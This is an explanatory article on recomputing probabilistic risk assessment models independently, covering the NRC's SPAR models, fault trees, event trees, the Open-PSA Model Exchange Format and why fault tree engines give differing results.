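# Recomputing risk models independently: exchange formats, software differences and AI risk models

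## What does it mean to recompute a risk model independently?

A quantitative risk model consists of events, the logical or probabilistic links between them, and numbers. An analyst uses it to compute a risk figure, such as the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core at a nuclear power plant, or the chance that an attack on a computer system succeeds. Engineers call building and computing such models probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) or probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). A PRA report describes the model and gives the result. A reader can judge whether the description sounds sensible, but usually can't tell whether the result follows from it unless somebody computes the figure again.

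The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this with its own Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models. It set them up to support independent evaluations of risk, even though the companies that operate the plants have models too. Keeping two sets costs money, and in 2016 NRC staff looked at alternatives. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017), one option was to use the operators' results. The steering committee stopped work on that option because it would compromise the agency's independence. Another option was to buy the operators' software and run their models. The preliminary cost estimate for 2019 was $6.5 million to $16.9 million, compared with $5.4 million for keeping SPAR. The committee dropped this option too, because of the cost and because the industry showed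 little interest.

*Atomic Speedometers*, a blog post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, likens the operators' models to speedometers and the NRC's to radar guns. The analogy shows why a regulator wants its own reading, but a radar gun measures speed directly, while a SPAR model is another calculation that the NRC benchmarks against the operator's model. Neither gives the true risk when the two disagree, but the regulator can investigate why. The NRC Office of the Inspector General traces most of the disagreement to input assumptions and to the conditions each side assumes at the outset, more than to the models themselves. For advanced AI, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a similar arrangement, in which developers model the risks and independent experts audit the models.

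### An example small enough to check by hand

Suppose an attacker must first gain access to a system (event A, probability 0.5) and then needs at least one of two routes to work (B, probability 0.4, and C, probability 0.3). The three events are independent, meaning that learning whether one happened doesn't change the probabilities of the others. Both routes fail with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so at least one works with probability 0.58. The attack therefore succeeds with probability exactly 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29.

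Risk analysts can draw this in several ways. One is a fault tree, which works backwards from the outcome, through gates, to the combinations of events that cause it. Here the outcome, "attack succeeds", is the output of an AND gate. The inputs to that gate are A and the output of an OR gate, which combines B and C. A, B and C are basic events, which sit at the bottom of the tree and get their probabilities directly. According to the NRC, analysts stop at basic events because the available failure data don't support a finer breakdown. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) gives the arithmetic for independent events. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its inputs. An OR gate multiplies the probabilities that each input does *not* occur and subtracts the product from 1. In this example, the OR gate gives 0.58 and the AND gate 0.29.

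A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the outcome. The example has two, {A, B} and {A, C}. The combination {A, B, C} is also enough, but it isn't minimal, because the attack still succeeds if either B or C alone is removed. In an example from the NRC's glossary, a plant loses outside power and all its emergency diesel generators fail, so the electric cooling pumps stop. Adding "the pumps break down" to the list doesn't change the outcome. Many fault tree programs calculate from the minimal cut sets, and some of them only approximate the exact answer.

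An event tree runs forwards. It starts from an initiating event and branches at each step that can succeed or fail. The NRC illustrates it with a parachutist: the jump is the initiating event, the main chute opens or doesn't, and if it doesn't, the reserve chute opens or doesn't. For the attack, the tree has four endings:

| Access gained? | Route B works? | Route C works? | Probability | Ending |
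|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | – | – | 0.50 | attack fails |
| yes | yes | – | 0.20 | attack succeeds |
| yes | no | yes | 0.09 | attack succeeds |
| yes | no | no | 0.21 | attack fails |

The two successful endings add up to 0.29.

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing into it. In the example, arrows run from A, B and C to a fourth variable, "success". Its conditional probability table lists the probabilities of success and failure for each of the eight combinations of its three yes-or-no parents. The attack is certain to succeed in three of them (access with B only, access with C only, and access with both) and certain to fail in the other five. Adding the probabilities of the three successful combinations gives 0.14 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.29. If the attacker sometimes fails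 even when a route is open, the table could hold 0.9 instead of 1, whereas a fault tree would need another basic event.

### Model, file, engine and settings

A result such as "the model gives 0.29" depends on four things. The first is the model itself, which consists of A, B and C, the way they combine, and the three probabilities. The second is the file that stores the model, which could be a spreadsheet, a file in a program's private format, or one in an exchange format (a documented format meant to carry models between programs). The third is the engine, the part of a program that computes results from the model. The fourth is the settings chosen for that run, such as the number of random samples or the truncation limit, which is the probability below which the engine discards minimal cut sets.

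Open-PSA, a project to give PRA programs a common exchange format, requires that two correct programs never interpret the same file differently, but allows them to return different results if they calculate by different methods. When two programs disagree, one may have misread the file, or both may have read it correctly and computed in different ways. An auditor who gets 0.27 where the report has 0.29 can't tell which from the figures alone, and will struggle to find out without knowing the model version, engine and settings behind the original. Jahanian warns that fault tree tools can obscure the calculation, so the soundness of a result often depends on how well the user knows the method and the tool.

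### Four levels of independence

Requantification means computing a risk model's results again, and it can be more or less independent of the original work. A rerun uses the same model file and the same program. A transfer means moving the model into a different program and computing it there. In a rebuild, somebody writes the model again from its documentation, without the original file. Re-estimation means obtaining the input numbers again, for example from new experts.

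The more familiar words "reproduce" and "replicate" are best avoided here because some fields use them in opposite senses, as the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) points out. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, swapped its two definitions in 2020 to match other fields, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. The two bodies' definitions still differ slightly. ACM defines replicating a computational result as getting it from independently developed artifacts, which is close to a rebuild, while the National Academies define it as collecting new data, which is closer to re-estimation. Neither has a separate word for a transfer.

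In the A-B-C example, a rerun would immediately show if the report had misprinted 0.29 as 0.92 or quoted a result from last month's version of the file. It would not reveal errors in the file or the engine, because it uses both again. As the National Academies put it, rerunning mistaken code gives results that are "consistent but still incorrect". Even a rerun can be difficult. The National Academies cite one attempt on 67 economics papers that reproduced half of them, and another on computer-systems research in which the software could be built for only 108 of 231 studies.

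Next, suppose the engine has a bug, such as mishandling an event that appears in two places in the tree. A rerun will repeat the bug, but a transfer to a program with a different engine will probably expose it, unless both engines share the same code or the same mistake. Now suppose instead that the modeller meant "B or C" but typed an AND gate. The file then specifies that the attacker needs both routes, and the answer is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06. Every program that reads the file properly will return 0.06, so the transfer will appear to succeed even though the figure is too low by a factor of almost five.

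A rebuild catches this error if the documentation says "or". In *Making Models Match*, a paper on simulations of many interacting agents, Wilensky and Rand (2007) distinguish the conceptual model, a description that always leaves some room for interpretation, from the implementation, which a computer can run. They list six ways in which a new implementation can differ from the old, ordered from least to most likely to change the results: time, hardware, language, toolkit, algorithm and authors. A rebuild by outsiders can vary all six, but this makes a mismatch harder to interpret, since the fault may lie in the original, the documentation or the rebuild.

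Details that look harmless can also matter. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) adapted one simulation of a society to reproduce the results of another. They knowingly left in place one difference that they judged small, but it turned out to matter. One program gave every agent exactly one turn per round, while the other picked an agent at random for each turn, so some agents went twice and others not at all.

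None of this tests the input numbers. If the original experts put the chance of access at 0.5 and a fresh panel says 0.8, the answer rises to 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.464, and only re-estimation would reveal the difference. When data are thin, PRA analysts usually get such numbers through expert elicitation, which the NRC describes as a formal, structured and documented process for obtaining experts' judgments. Re-estimation alone would not have corrected the mistyped AND gate, because the new numbers would have gone into the old file. Work at one of the four levels can therefore miss errors that a lower level would catch.

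Some errors can survive all four. The example assumes that B and C are independent. If both routes depend on the same unpatched flaw, and C only works when B does, the second route adds nothing and the true figure is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A team that rebuilds the model from documentation stating "independent" will repeat the mistake. It will also leave out any third route that nobody thought of. Wilensky and Rand use "verification" for checking a program against its description and "validation" for checking it against the real world. Recomputation is mostly verification, though rebuilding a model can prompt someone to question the description.

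### When are two numbers the same?

In the strictest sense, recomputing a model means getting identical digits, and the example fails that test. In the double-precision arithmetic that most software uses, 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) comes out as 0.29000000000000004, while adding the three successful rows of the Bayesian network in the order 0.06, 0.14, 0.09 gives 0.29. Computers round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the last digits. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) study a more awkward case, in which the same parallel program gives different results from one run to the next because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. Requiring identical digits is still useful for a rerun on the same machine, where any difference is a clue that something has changed.

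For most other purposes, it is sensible to require only that results be equal up to rounding. The National Academies accept a range of variation in such cases and treat the slightly different outputs as equally credible, but only once someone has understood the numerical causes. Printed figures are rounded more coarsely. A reported 0.29 could stand for anything from 0.285 to 0.295, so an outsider who gets 0.287 can conclude only that the two figures don't conflict.

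Equality within sampling error applies when the engine uses Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates a result by drawing random values for the inputs many times. With 10,000 simulated attacks, about 95% of runs of the A-B-C example will land between 0.281 and 0.299, so two programs that return 0.284 and 0.293 agree as closely as can be expected. This standard can be far too easy to meet. If the true probability were 1 in 100,000, about nine in ten runs of that size would contain no successful attack, and two programs could both report zero even if one had the probability wrong by a factor of five. Axtell and colleagues required distributions of results that were "statistically indistinguishable", but for one set of comparisons they had ten runs of each model, and a test on so few runs can easily miss a moderate difference.

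Last, two numbers can count as the same because they lead to the same decision. If a company has promised to act whenever the chance of a successful attack exceeds 0.25, then 0.27 and 0.29 are interchangeable, but with a threshold of 0.28 they aren't. Wilensky and Rand describe a related standard, relational alignment, under which two models need only show the same pattern, for instance that raising one input raises the output in both. Agreement on the decision is often the most forgiving of the four meanings, but not always. Suppose the company can either halve the chance of access or close route B entirely, but not both. Halving access lowers the risk to 0.145, and closing route B lowers it to 0.150. An engine that is off by 0.01 on just one of those figures would pass many tolerance tests, yet it could still reverse the choice.

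## What does the Open-PSA Model Exchange Format record?

Moving a risk model into a second program requires a file that both programs can read. For fault trees and event trees, the main candidate is the Open-PSA Model Exchange Format. It uses XML, which stores structured data as text with named tags around each item. The format covers most parts of a conventional PRA model in detail, but it records much less about how an analyst computed the result, which is equally important to an auditor.

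### Where the format came from

Analysts, researchers, software companies and utilities began talking informally in April 2007, according to the Open-PSA Initiative's *Announcement* (2007) of its first US workshop. Epstein (2010), in *A Short History of Open PSA*, says the Initiative's creators included the French companies EDF and AREVA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Relcon Scandpower, the maker of the program RiskSpectrum.

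The Open-PSA Initiative had several complaints about PRA software. Modellers relied on too many features specific to one program, so an analyst who built a model in CAFTA, used mainly by US plant owners, couldn't simply run it in RiskSpectrum or in SAPHIRE, the NRC's program. This made it hard to check a calculation with a second engine. The Initiative also objected to approximations with unknown errors. Large models were hard to understand too, because the gates and basic events alone gave a reader little idea of why the analyst had included them. The Initiative took its remedy from the structured programming movement of the 1970s, which made programmers declare each variable and its type at the start of a program.

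Epstein's slides include a proposal to the engineering society ASME for a "Standard Model Representation Format". Each program would keep its own internal format and exchange models through the shared one. The name didn't last, although one example in the Open-PSA Initiative's *Organization of a Model* still has "smrf" as its outermost tag. Older formats could already represent fault trees, but Epstein, Reinhart and Rauzy wrote in *Validation of the Open PSA Model Exchange Format* that they knew of none that covered event trees, the probability distributions of basic events or the results of a computation.

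Steven Epstein of ABS Consulting and Antoine Rauzy, a French researcher on fault tree algorithms, edited the drafts of version 2.0 of the format in 2008. A first version was available that December. Nine organisations pledged between €3,000 and €7,500 each towards translating RiskSpectrum models into the format, and the project tested the result on a model of the German nuclear plant at Brunsbüttel.

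The Open-PSA Initiative's public documentation, *The Open-PSA Model Exchange Format* (2017), is still at version 2.0 and was last updated on 4 October 2017. A 2020 conference paper, *The New Open-PSA Format*, presents a new version that takes its way of structuring models from S2ML, a language that borrows from object-oriented programming. The label "Open-PSA" therefore doesn't show which version a file uses, and the outermost tag in the 2017 version has no field for a version number.

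### Fault trees

The format has four layers for the parts of a model and a fifth for results. The layers are categories of content, and a single file usually mixes several of them.

In the Open-PSA Initiative's *Fault Tree Layer*, a fault tree is a set of equations. Each has a name on the left and a logical formula on the right. A gate is anything that appears on the left, and a basic event appears only on the right. The attack example from the previous section needs two equations: "success = A and route" and "route = B or C". In XML, with the probabilities added, it looks like this:

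```xml
<?xml version="1.0"?>
<opsa-mef>
  <define-fault-tree name="attack">
    <define-gate name="success">
      <and>
        <basic-event name="A"/>
        <gate name="route"/>
      </and>
    </define-gate>
    <define-gate name="route">
      <or>
        <basic-event name="B"/>
        <basic-event name="C"/>
      </or>
    </define-gate>
    <define-basic-event name="A">
      <label>Attacker gains access</label>
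      <float value="0.5"/>
    </define-basic-event>
    <define-basic-event name="B">
      <float value="0.4"/>
    </define-basic-event>
    <define-basic-event name="C">
      <float value="0.3"/>
    </define-basic-event>
  </define-fault-tree>
</opsa-mef>
```

The first line only identifies the file as XML. The `opsa-mef` tag opens the model, and `define-fault-tree` opens a container named "attack". The next block defines the gate "success", whose `and` tag joins basic event A to a second gate, "route". The file can refer to "route" before defining it because the format separates definitions from references. The `define-gate` tag creates a gate, while plain `gate` points to one. The next block defines "route" as B or C. The last three blocks give the basic events their probabilities, where `float` means an ordinary decimal number. The `label` is a comment for human readers. Tags that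 begin with a slash close the blocks in reverse order.

The file does not mark "success" as the outcome of interest, so a program has to infer this from the fact that no other gate refers to it. The file also does not state that A, B and C are independent. Independence is the default, and an analyst has to add any dependence between them.

Software can check such a file against a schema, a formal grammar that specifies which tags may appear where, but this check misses some problems. The file would still pass if somebody deleted all three probabilities, because they are optional. It would also pass if a gate depended on itself, an error that programs have to look for separately, or if the file defined B twice, first as 0.4 and then as 0.6. When there are two definitions, the Initiative wants programs to give a warning and use the last one, which makes the answer 0.36. A program that used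 the first would return 0.29.

A mistake in the documentation also undermines the Initiative's aim that no two correct programs should interpret a file differently. A NAND gate is true unless all its inputs are true. The *Fault Tree Layer* treats NAND as associative, meaning that the grouping of inputs doesn't matter, and therefore defines it for two inputs only, though the schema allows any number. But NAND isn't associative. If A, B and C are independent and have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the probability that they aren't all true is 0.94. Applying the two-input definition to A and B, and then to that result and C, gives 0.76. Starting with B and C gives 0.56. NOR gates have the same problem. Three-input NAND gates are probably rare in real fault trees, so the mistake may never have caused any harm, but two programmers could follow the text and still interpret the same gate differently.

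Some old programs don't distinguish capital letters from small ones, so an event named "b" could collide with one named "B". In big models written by several people, two gates may also have the same name. The format lets an analyst make an element private to its container, and other parts of the model can then refer to it by a path such as "attack.B".

### Probabilities and distributions

In the stochastic layer, a basic event's probability can be a fixed number or a formula made of numbers, named parameters and mathematical operators. The Open-PSA Initiative's *Anatomy of the Model Exchange Format* uses the example 1 − exp(−λt), the probability that a component with a constant failure rate λ has failed by time t. With λ = 0.001 per hour and t = 100 hours, this probability is about 0.095.

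Analysts don't have to write out the most common formulas, because the format has built-in versions:

| Built-in function | What it describes | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | a component that fails at a constant rate, without repair | failure rate, time |
| GLM | a component that may fail at the start, fails at a constant rate afterwards and gets repaired at a constant rate | initial failure probability, failure rate, repair rate, time |
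| Weibull | a component whose failure rate can rise or fall with age | scale, shape, starting time, time |
| Periodic test | a component whose failure stays hidden until the next test | failure rate, test interval and other details of testing and repair |

A separate set of distributions (uniform, normal, log-normal, gamma, beta and histogram) describes uncertainty about the inputs. If an analyst thinks route B's probability could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, a `uniform-deviate` with those limits can replace the fixed 0.4 in the file. Under Monte Carlo sampling, the chance of a successful attack then varies from 0.255 to 0.325, and its mean is still 0.29.

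Analysts can also express many distributions that aren't on either list. The Gompertz distribution, for example, describes failure rates that grow exponentially with age. The probability of failure by time t is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−a(exp(bt) − 1)),

where a and b are parameters. This needs only subtraction, multiplication and the exponential function, so the file can contain the exact formula as a set of nested tags. With a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and t = 2, the answer is about 0.158.

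Uncertainty distributions take a little more work to express. A symmetric triangular distribution, for instance, can be written as the sum of two independent uniform draws. When no simple formula exists, a histogram with narrow bars can approximate the shape. The format also allows calls to external functions, but then part of the model is code outside the XML file, which the recipient also needs.

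### Rules that change the logic

Analysts want to include common cause groups and substitutions, which don't fit neatly into AND and OR gates. The Initiative puts them in a meta-logical layer.

A common cause group is a set of basic events that aren't independent, such as the failures of two identical pumps that could share a manufacturing defect. The format supports several standard models of such groups, all of which split each event into independent pieces. In the simplest, the beta-factor model, a fixed fraction of each component's failure probability comes from a shared cause that disables the whole group. For example, if each pump fails with probability 0.01 and the shared fraction is 10%, each pump has a failure of its own with probability 0.009, and both are exposed to one common failure with probability 0.001. The chance of losing both pumps is then about 0.00108, about 11 times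 the 0.0001 it would be if their failures were fully independent.

Substitutions cover three techniques that PRA programs traditionally apply by editing the list of minimal cut sets. In the attack example, that list has two entries, {A, B} and {A, C}.

- A delete term removes a combination that can't happen, such as two safety systems being out for maintenance together when the plant's rules forbid it. If it removes {A, C}, only {A, B} is left and the answer falls to 0.20.
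- A recovery rule adds an event to certain cut sets, often to represent an operator who steps in. Suppose defenders have a 50% chance of stopping an attacker who takes route C. The rule adds "defenders fail", with probability 0.5, to {A, C}. The answer becomes 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.245.
- An exchange event swaps one event for another in certain cut sets. Replacing C with a version that has probability 0.15 also gives 0.245.

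The format represents all three in the same general way: if a stated condition holds, replace these events with that one. Making the rules explicit is better than leaving them in a program's private settings. However, the Initiative accepts that most programs will implement only part of the format, and it considers XML useful partly because a program can easily ignore the parts it doesn't need. An engine that skipped the recovery rule in the example would return 0.29 instead of 0.245, even if it correctly read everything it supports. An auditor therefore has to know which constructs each engine supports and whether it gives a warning when it leaves one out.

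### Why event trees are small programs

Programs generally interpret fault trees the same way, but according to the Open-PSA Initiative's *Event Tree Layer*, event trees have no common interpretation.

In the simplest reading, an engine follows each path from left to right and adds a condition at every fork. For the path on which the attacker gains access, finds route B closed and gets through by route C, the engine starts with "A", adds "not B" and then adds "C", which gives the same 0.09 as before.

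Real event trees are more complicated. One tree may serve several initiating events. Analysts also use house events, which are switches set to true or false, and may flip one partway along a path to change how later fault trees behave. The right fault tree for a fork may depend on what failed earlier. Some programs ignore success branches, or have an option to, and some modellers make use of this. In the path above, "not B" is a success branch, because a closed route is a success for the defender. A program that ignored it would give the path a probability of 0.15 rather than 0.09, and the total risk would rise from 0.29 to 0.35.

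For these reasons the Initiative treats event trees as "a kind of graphical programming language". The file stores the tree's forks, paths and endings, along with instructions attached to its branches. The engine carries out these instructions as it moves through the tree. Two of them are `collect-formula`, which adds a logical condition to the path, and `collect-expression`, which multiplies the path's probability by a number.

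Collecting formulas and multiplying probabilities at each fork can give very different results. Suppose routes B and C each work exactly when the same unpatched flaw is present, and the flaw has a probability of 0.2. On a path where both routes work, an engine that collects formulas counts the flaw as one event and uses 0.2. If the analyst instead sets the engine to multiply by 0.2 at each fork, it gets 0.04.

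Other instructions set the values of house events, gates, basic events and parameters. By default, a new value applies to everything further along the path. To use it for just one fault tree, an analyst has to set the value, collect the tree and then restore the old value. An instruction can also apply a change backwards along the path, a feature that the Initiative says "should be handled with much care". Instructions can be conditional, so that a failure rate is 0.001 after one initiating event and 0.002 after another. The end of one event tree can also lead into the start of another. Instructions are carried out in order, so swapping a "set" and a "collect" can change the answer even if every gate and number in the file stays the same.

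The documentation also has an error in its introductory example, which gives formulas for six paths. One formula requires event F both to happen and not to happen, which would make the path impossible. The second F should presumably be H. A careful programmer will notice, but anyone who copied the formula into a test case would be checking software against a wrong answer.

After the engine has processed the tree, the analyst can group endings with similar consequences, such as core melt, and request the total for the group. The format can also divide a plant's time into phases, such as operation and maintenance, with different settings for each.

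### What the format records about a run

The report layer is for results and information about how a program produced them. The Open-PSA Initiative's *Report Layer* has a useful checklist of facts about a run, but it has no tags for these facts and doesn't require any of them. The Initiative has defined a grammar for only three kinds of result: lists of minimal cut sets, statistical measures such as means and quantiles, and curves.

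| Item | On the checklist? | Defined field? |
|---|---|---|
| Program and its version | yes | no |
| Approximations used | yes | no |
| Truncation limits | yes | no |
| Limits on the number of events, paths or cut sets | yes | no |
| Treatment of success branches | yes | no |
| Whether the program applied delete terms, recovery rules or exchange events | yes | no |
| Version of the model | no, only its name and size | no |
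| Number of random samples and the seed that started them | no | no |
| Minimal cut sets | – | yes |
| Mean, standard deviation and quantiles | – | yes, all optional |

The missing model version looks like an oversight, because the Initiative mentions it in its own overview of the format as something the report layer should contain. Omitting the number of samples is more serious, because without it nobody can judge whether two Monte Carlo results differ by more than chance.

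Even where a grammar exists, it requires very little. A statistical measure with no name, mean or quantiles would pass the schema check. The headline figure has no field of its own either. A program could store the example's 0.29 as the mean of a statistical measure, or attach it to the list of cut sets as an extra attribute. Both are valid, so another program would have no fixed place to read it from.

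The Initiative argues that standardising everything is almost impossible and probably not even desirable, because programs produce very different results and people keep inventing new methods. That justifies not prescribing a format for every kind of result, but it is a poor reason to leave out fields for the program's version and truncation limit, which are short and wouldn't restrict anybody's methods. An engine that doesn't truncate could enter "none" for the limit.

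The model file itself also has no place for results. The schema allows twelve kinds of content directly inside the `opsa-mef` tag, including fault trees, event trees and common cause groups, but no reports. A developer who shares only the model file therefore usually shares no record of the run. As a workaround, users can attach their own attributes to the model, each with a name and a value. A company could use them to record "engine", "version" and "cutoff". But another company might choose different names, and a person would then have to match them up before software could compare the two.

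### Which programs use it

XFTA, a fault tree engine from 2012, is one of two free engines that can compute models in the format. Arbre-Analyste, a free fault tree editor, combines the format with XFTA, so an analyst can draw a tree instead of typing XML. Its *XFTA manual* covers the fault tree, stochastic and meta-logical layers.

The other engine, SCRAM, also handles event trees and can check a file without computing anything, which is useful even to someone who plans to run the model elsewhere. Its feature list also includes common cause models, phases and substitutions. The code is open source, so an auditor who gets a surprising result can look at how the program reached it. A package for the statistical language R translates fault trees into the format and sends them to SCRAM.

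Commercial software has more limited support for the format. Ansys medini analyze, a safety analysis program, can export fault trees to it. However, Ansys describes the export as experimental in *Exchange with 3rd Party FTA Tools*, and users have to switch it on in the preferences.

Newer academic work keeps a link to the format but isn't built on it. NC State University describes the OpenPRA Initiative as a public forum for advancing PRA methods and software, much as Open-PSA's founders described theirs. OpenPRA's *Interface OpenPSASerializable* specifies how parts of its software can be written out as Open-PSA XML, and includes an optional entry for the format version, which the XML's outermost tag lacks. But OpenPRA also has its own schema. According to OpenPRA's *PRA Technical Elements Documentation*, the schema follows the latest standards for advanced reactors that don't use ordinary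 water as a coolant, and it uses JSON, another general text format for data.

The big nuclear PSA programs, RiskSpectrum, CAFTA, SAPHIRE and RISKMAN, have their own formats. RISKMAN comes from ABS Consulting, where Epstein worked. Epstein and colleagues reported that RiskSpectrum had about 400 customers and called it the most widely used PSA software in the world. The validation project had to create separate translators for RiskSpectrum and CAFTA, so an auditor who receives a RiskSpectrum model and wants to run it in SCRAM has to trust a translator as well as two engines.

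## Why do fault tree programs give different answers to the same model?

Two engines can return different figures even when the model has been translated perfectly. Large fault trees take so much time and memory to compute exactly that most engines approximate, and the approximation depends on the program and its settings. The errors are usually tiny when every event is rare, but they can reach tens of percent when many of the events are likely.

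### Finding the minimal cut sets

Most engines start by turning the tree into a list of minimal cut sets, and many do this from the top down. For the attack example, the list begins with one entry, the gate "success". This is an AND gate, so the engine replaces it with both of its inputs in the same entry, {A, route}. The gate "route" is an OR gate, so the engine splits the entry into one copy per input, {A, B} and {A, C}. Once only basic events are left, the engine deletes any entry that contains all the events of another, because such an entry isn't minimal.

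According to *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (Bouissou, Khan and colleagues, 2020), RiskSpectrum's engine builds on MOCUS, a top-down algorithm from the 1970s. Two correct engines that keep every cut set should produce the same list for a tree like this one, but they can still calculate different probabilities for the tree.

### From cut sets to a probability

The simplest method is the rare-event approximation, which adds the probabilities of the cut sets. *XFTA* (Rauzy, 2012), the manual for the free engine of that name, gives this formula. In the attack example, {A, B} has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and {A, C} has 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the sum is 0.35. This is too high because both cut sets include the case in which A, B and C all happen, so the sum counts that case's probability, 0.06, twice. Subtracting it once gives the exact answer, 0.29.

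The min-cut upper bound treats the cut sets as if they were independent. It multiplies the probabilities that each one does not occur and subtracts the product from 1, which gives 1 − 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.32. This removes only some of the double counting, because both cut sets contain A, so if one has occurred, the other is more likely.

A binary decision diagram (BDD) gives the exact answer. It arranges the basic events as a series of yes-or-no questions. In the example, the first question is whether A happens. If it doesn't, the attack fails. If it does, the next question is whether B happens. If B happens, the attack succeeds, and this path has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If B doesn't happen, the attack succeeds only if C does, and that path has probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09. No two paths can both occur, so the engine can add these probabilities to get 0.29 without counting anything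 twice.

But BDDs can get very big. In the doctoral thesis *Analytical Solutions of Linked Fault Tree Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, Nusbaumer (2007) converted one complete accident sequence from the model of the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland into a BDD. The sequence had about 3,650 basic events, and the diagram had more than 1.5 million nodes. A BDD's size depends heavily on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is a very hard computational problem.

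Here are the three methods applied to the attack tree with different inputs:

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Sum | Upper bound | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| all 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.4375 | 0.375 |
| all 0.1 | 0.0200 | 0.0199 | 0.0190 |
| all 0.001 | 2.000 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.000 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.999 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the last row, both approximations are about 0.05% too high, which is far less than the uncertainty in most inputs. When every probability is 0.5, the sum is a third too high.

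There is no agreed point at which the approximations become unsafe. Aras and Diaconeasa (2025), in *Enhancement Assessment Framework for Probabilistic Risk Assessment Tools*, warn especially about probabilities above 0.5. Epstein and Rauzy (2005, online copy 2010), in *Can We Trust PSA?*, put the limit at about 0.01 and add that a large number of cut sets also causes trouble. In their example, a system fails if any three of its six components fail, and each component fails with probability 0.1. There are 20 minimal cut sets, each with probability 0.001, so the sum is 0.02. The exact answer is 0.01585, so the sum is 26% too high. In the attack tree, the same probability of 0.1 causes an error of only 5%. For the six components, the upper bound is 0.0198, which is hardly better than the sum.

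Either approximation is usually accurate enough for a nuclear model in which most components fail once in a thousand demands, but with step probabilities of 0.3 or 0.5 the error may be large enough to change a decision. In the earlier example, halving the chance of access gives an exact risk of 0.145, which is lower than the 0.150 from closing route B. The sum puts the risk after halving access at 0.175 and the upper bound puts it at 0.1675, so closing route B looks better under both. Both methods still give 0.150 for closing route B, because that leaves only one cut set and nothing is double counted.

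Knowing the name of the method isn't always enough to repeat the calculation. Zvoncek and Nusbaumer (2018), in *Comparison of MCUB and MCS BDD Fault Tree Solution Algorithms*, tested RiskSpectrum on a system of five components, each with a failure probability of 0.2. The system fails if the first component fails or if both of its two-component trains fail. A train fails if either of its components does. Applying the upper-bound formula to the five minimal cut sets gives 0.3205, but RiskSpectrum reported 0.30368, the exact value. The engine probably first merged each train's components into a single event with probability 0.36, which leaves two cut sets that share no events. An engine that did the same with routes B and C would return 0.29 for the attack, even with the upper bound selected.

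### Truncation

A large model can have more minimal cut sets than a computer can list, so engines discard those with probabilities below a truncation limit. In the attack example, a limit of 0.18 would remove {A, C} and leave a risk of 0.20. Truncation lowers the result and the rare-event approximation raises it, so a result may be about right only because the two errors cancel.

Epstein and Rauzy show that truncation can make an engine greatly underestimate the total probability. Suppose an engine keeps a thousand cut sets with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each and discards a million with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ each. It reports a total of 10⁻⁶, but the discarded cut sets add up to 10⁻⁵, so the full sum is 11 times the reported total. Epstein and Rauzy complain that most practitioners largely ignore this problem.

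Discarding cut sets below a limit doesn't always change the answer much. Bouissou and colleagues ran a prototype version of RiskSpectrum on a model of a nuclear plant's emergency power supply. All 467,474 cut sets gave 1.35 × 10⁻⁴. A limit of 10⁻¹⁰ kept only the first 1,187, which gave 1.34 × 10⁻⁴, and reduced the run time from 19 seconds to one. How much an engine loses depends on how quickly the probabilities fall further down the list, which the limit alone doesn't show. An auditor who has the model can lower the limit and see whether the answer changes. FIGSEQ, another program in the same comparison, calculates an upper bound on everything it has discarded, which is more useful to a reader than the limit.

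Default truncation limits also vary between programs. XFTA doesn't truncate unless the user sets a limit, which can apply to the probability of a cut set or to the number of events in it. Two people who run the same file in different programs with default settings may therefore be using very different limits.

Truncation can also interfere with later steps. Suppose a cut set consists of an initiating event that happens 0.01 times a year and three operator errors, each with probability 0.001. Their product is 10⁻¹¹, so an engine with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ will discard the cut set. But an operator who has already made one mistake may be more likely to make the next. If the analyst later sets the joint probability of the three errors to 10⁻⁵, the cut set should contribute 10⁻⁷, or 10,000 times more, but the engine has already discarded it. *Enhancement of Industry Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment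 Methods and Tools* (Vedros, Boring and colleagues, 2021), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, describes the usual precaution, which is to set the probabilities of the operator errors to 1 or some other high value, generate the cut sets, and only then put in the proper probabilities. An outsider who runs the model in a single step could get a lower figure from the same tree.

Results can be very stable when the settings stay the same. Vedros and colleagues ran a model with 14,343 basic events and 28,452 gates in an engine called FTREX. They tried versions 1.9 and 2.0, each compiled for 32-bit and 64-bit computers, and each with and without an additional program that manages parallel processing. With a truncation limit of 10⁻¹¹, all eight runs gave a core damage frequency of 2.82 × 10⁻⁵ and 92,163 cut sets. Only the running time varied, from 11.4 to 16.2 minutes. This is good evidence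 that upgrading the engine didn't change the result, but not that the result is accurate, because all eight runs could share the same approximation errors.

### Success branches

In the event tree for the attack, an engine that ignores "not B" calculates a total risk of 0.35 instead of 0.29. Many engines do something like this by default, because an ordinary cut set lists only things that go wrong and leaves out the systems that worked.

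Engines often handle this with the "delete term" technique. For each path through the event tree, the engine finds the combinations of failures that would cause the path, then deletes any that would also have broken a system that worked on that path. This removes impossible combinations, but the engine doesn't multiply the rest by the probability that the other systems worked, so it effectively sets that probability to 1. That is reasonable if systems fail less than about 5% of the time, but not if they fail 30% of the time, because the probabilities of the two branches at a fork then add up to 1.3.

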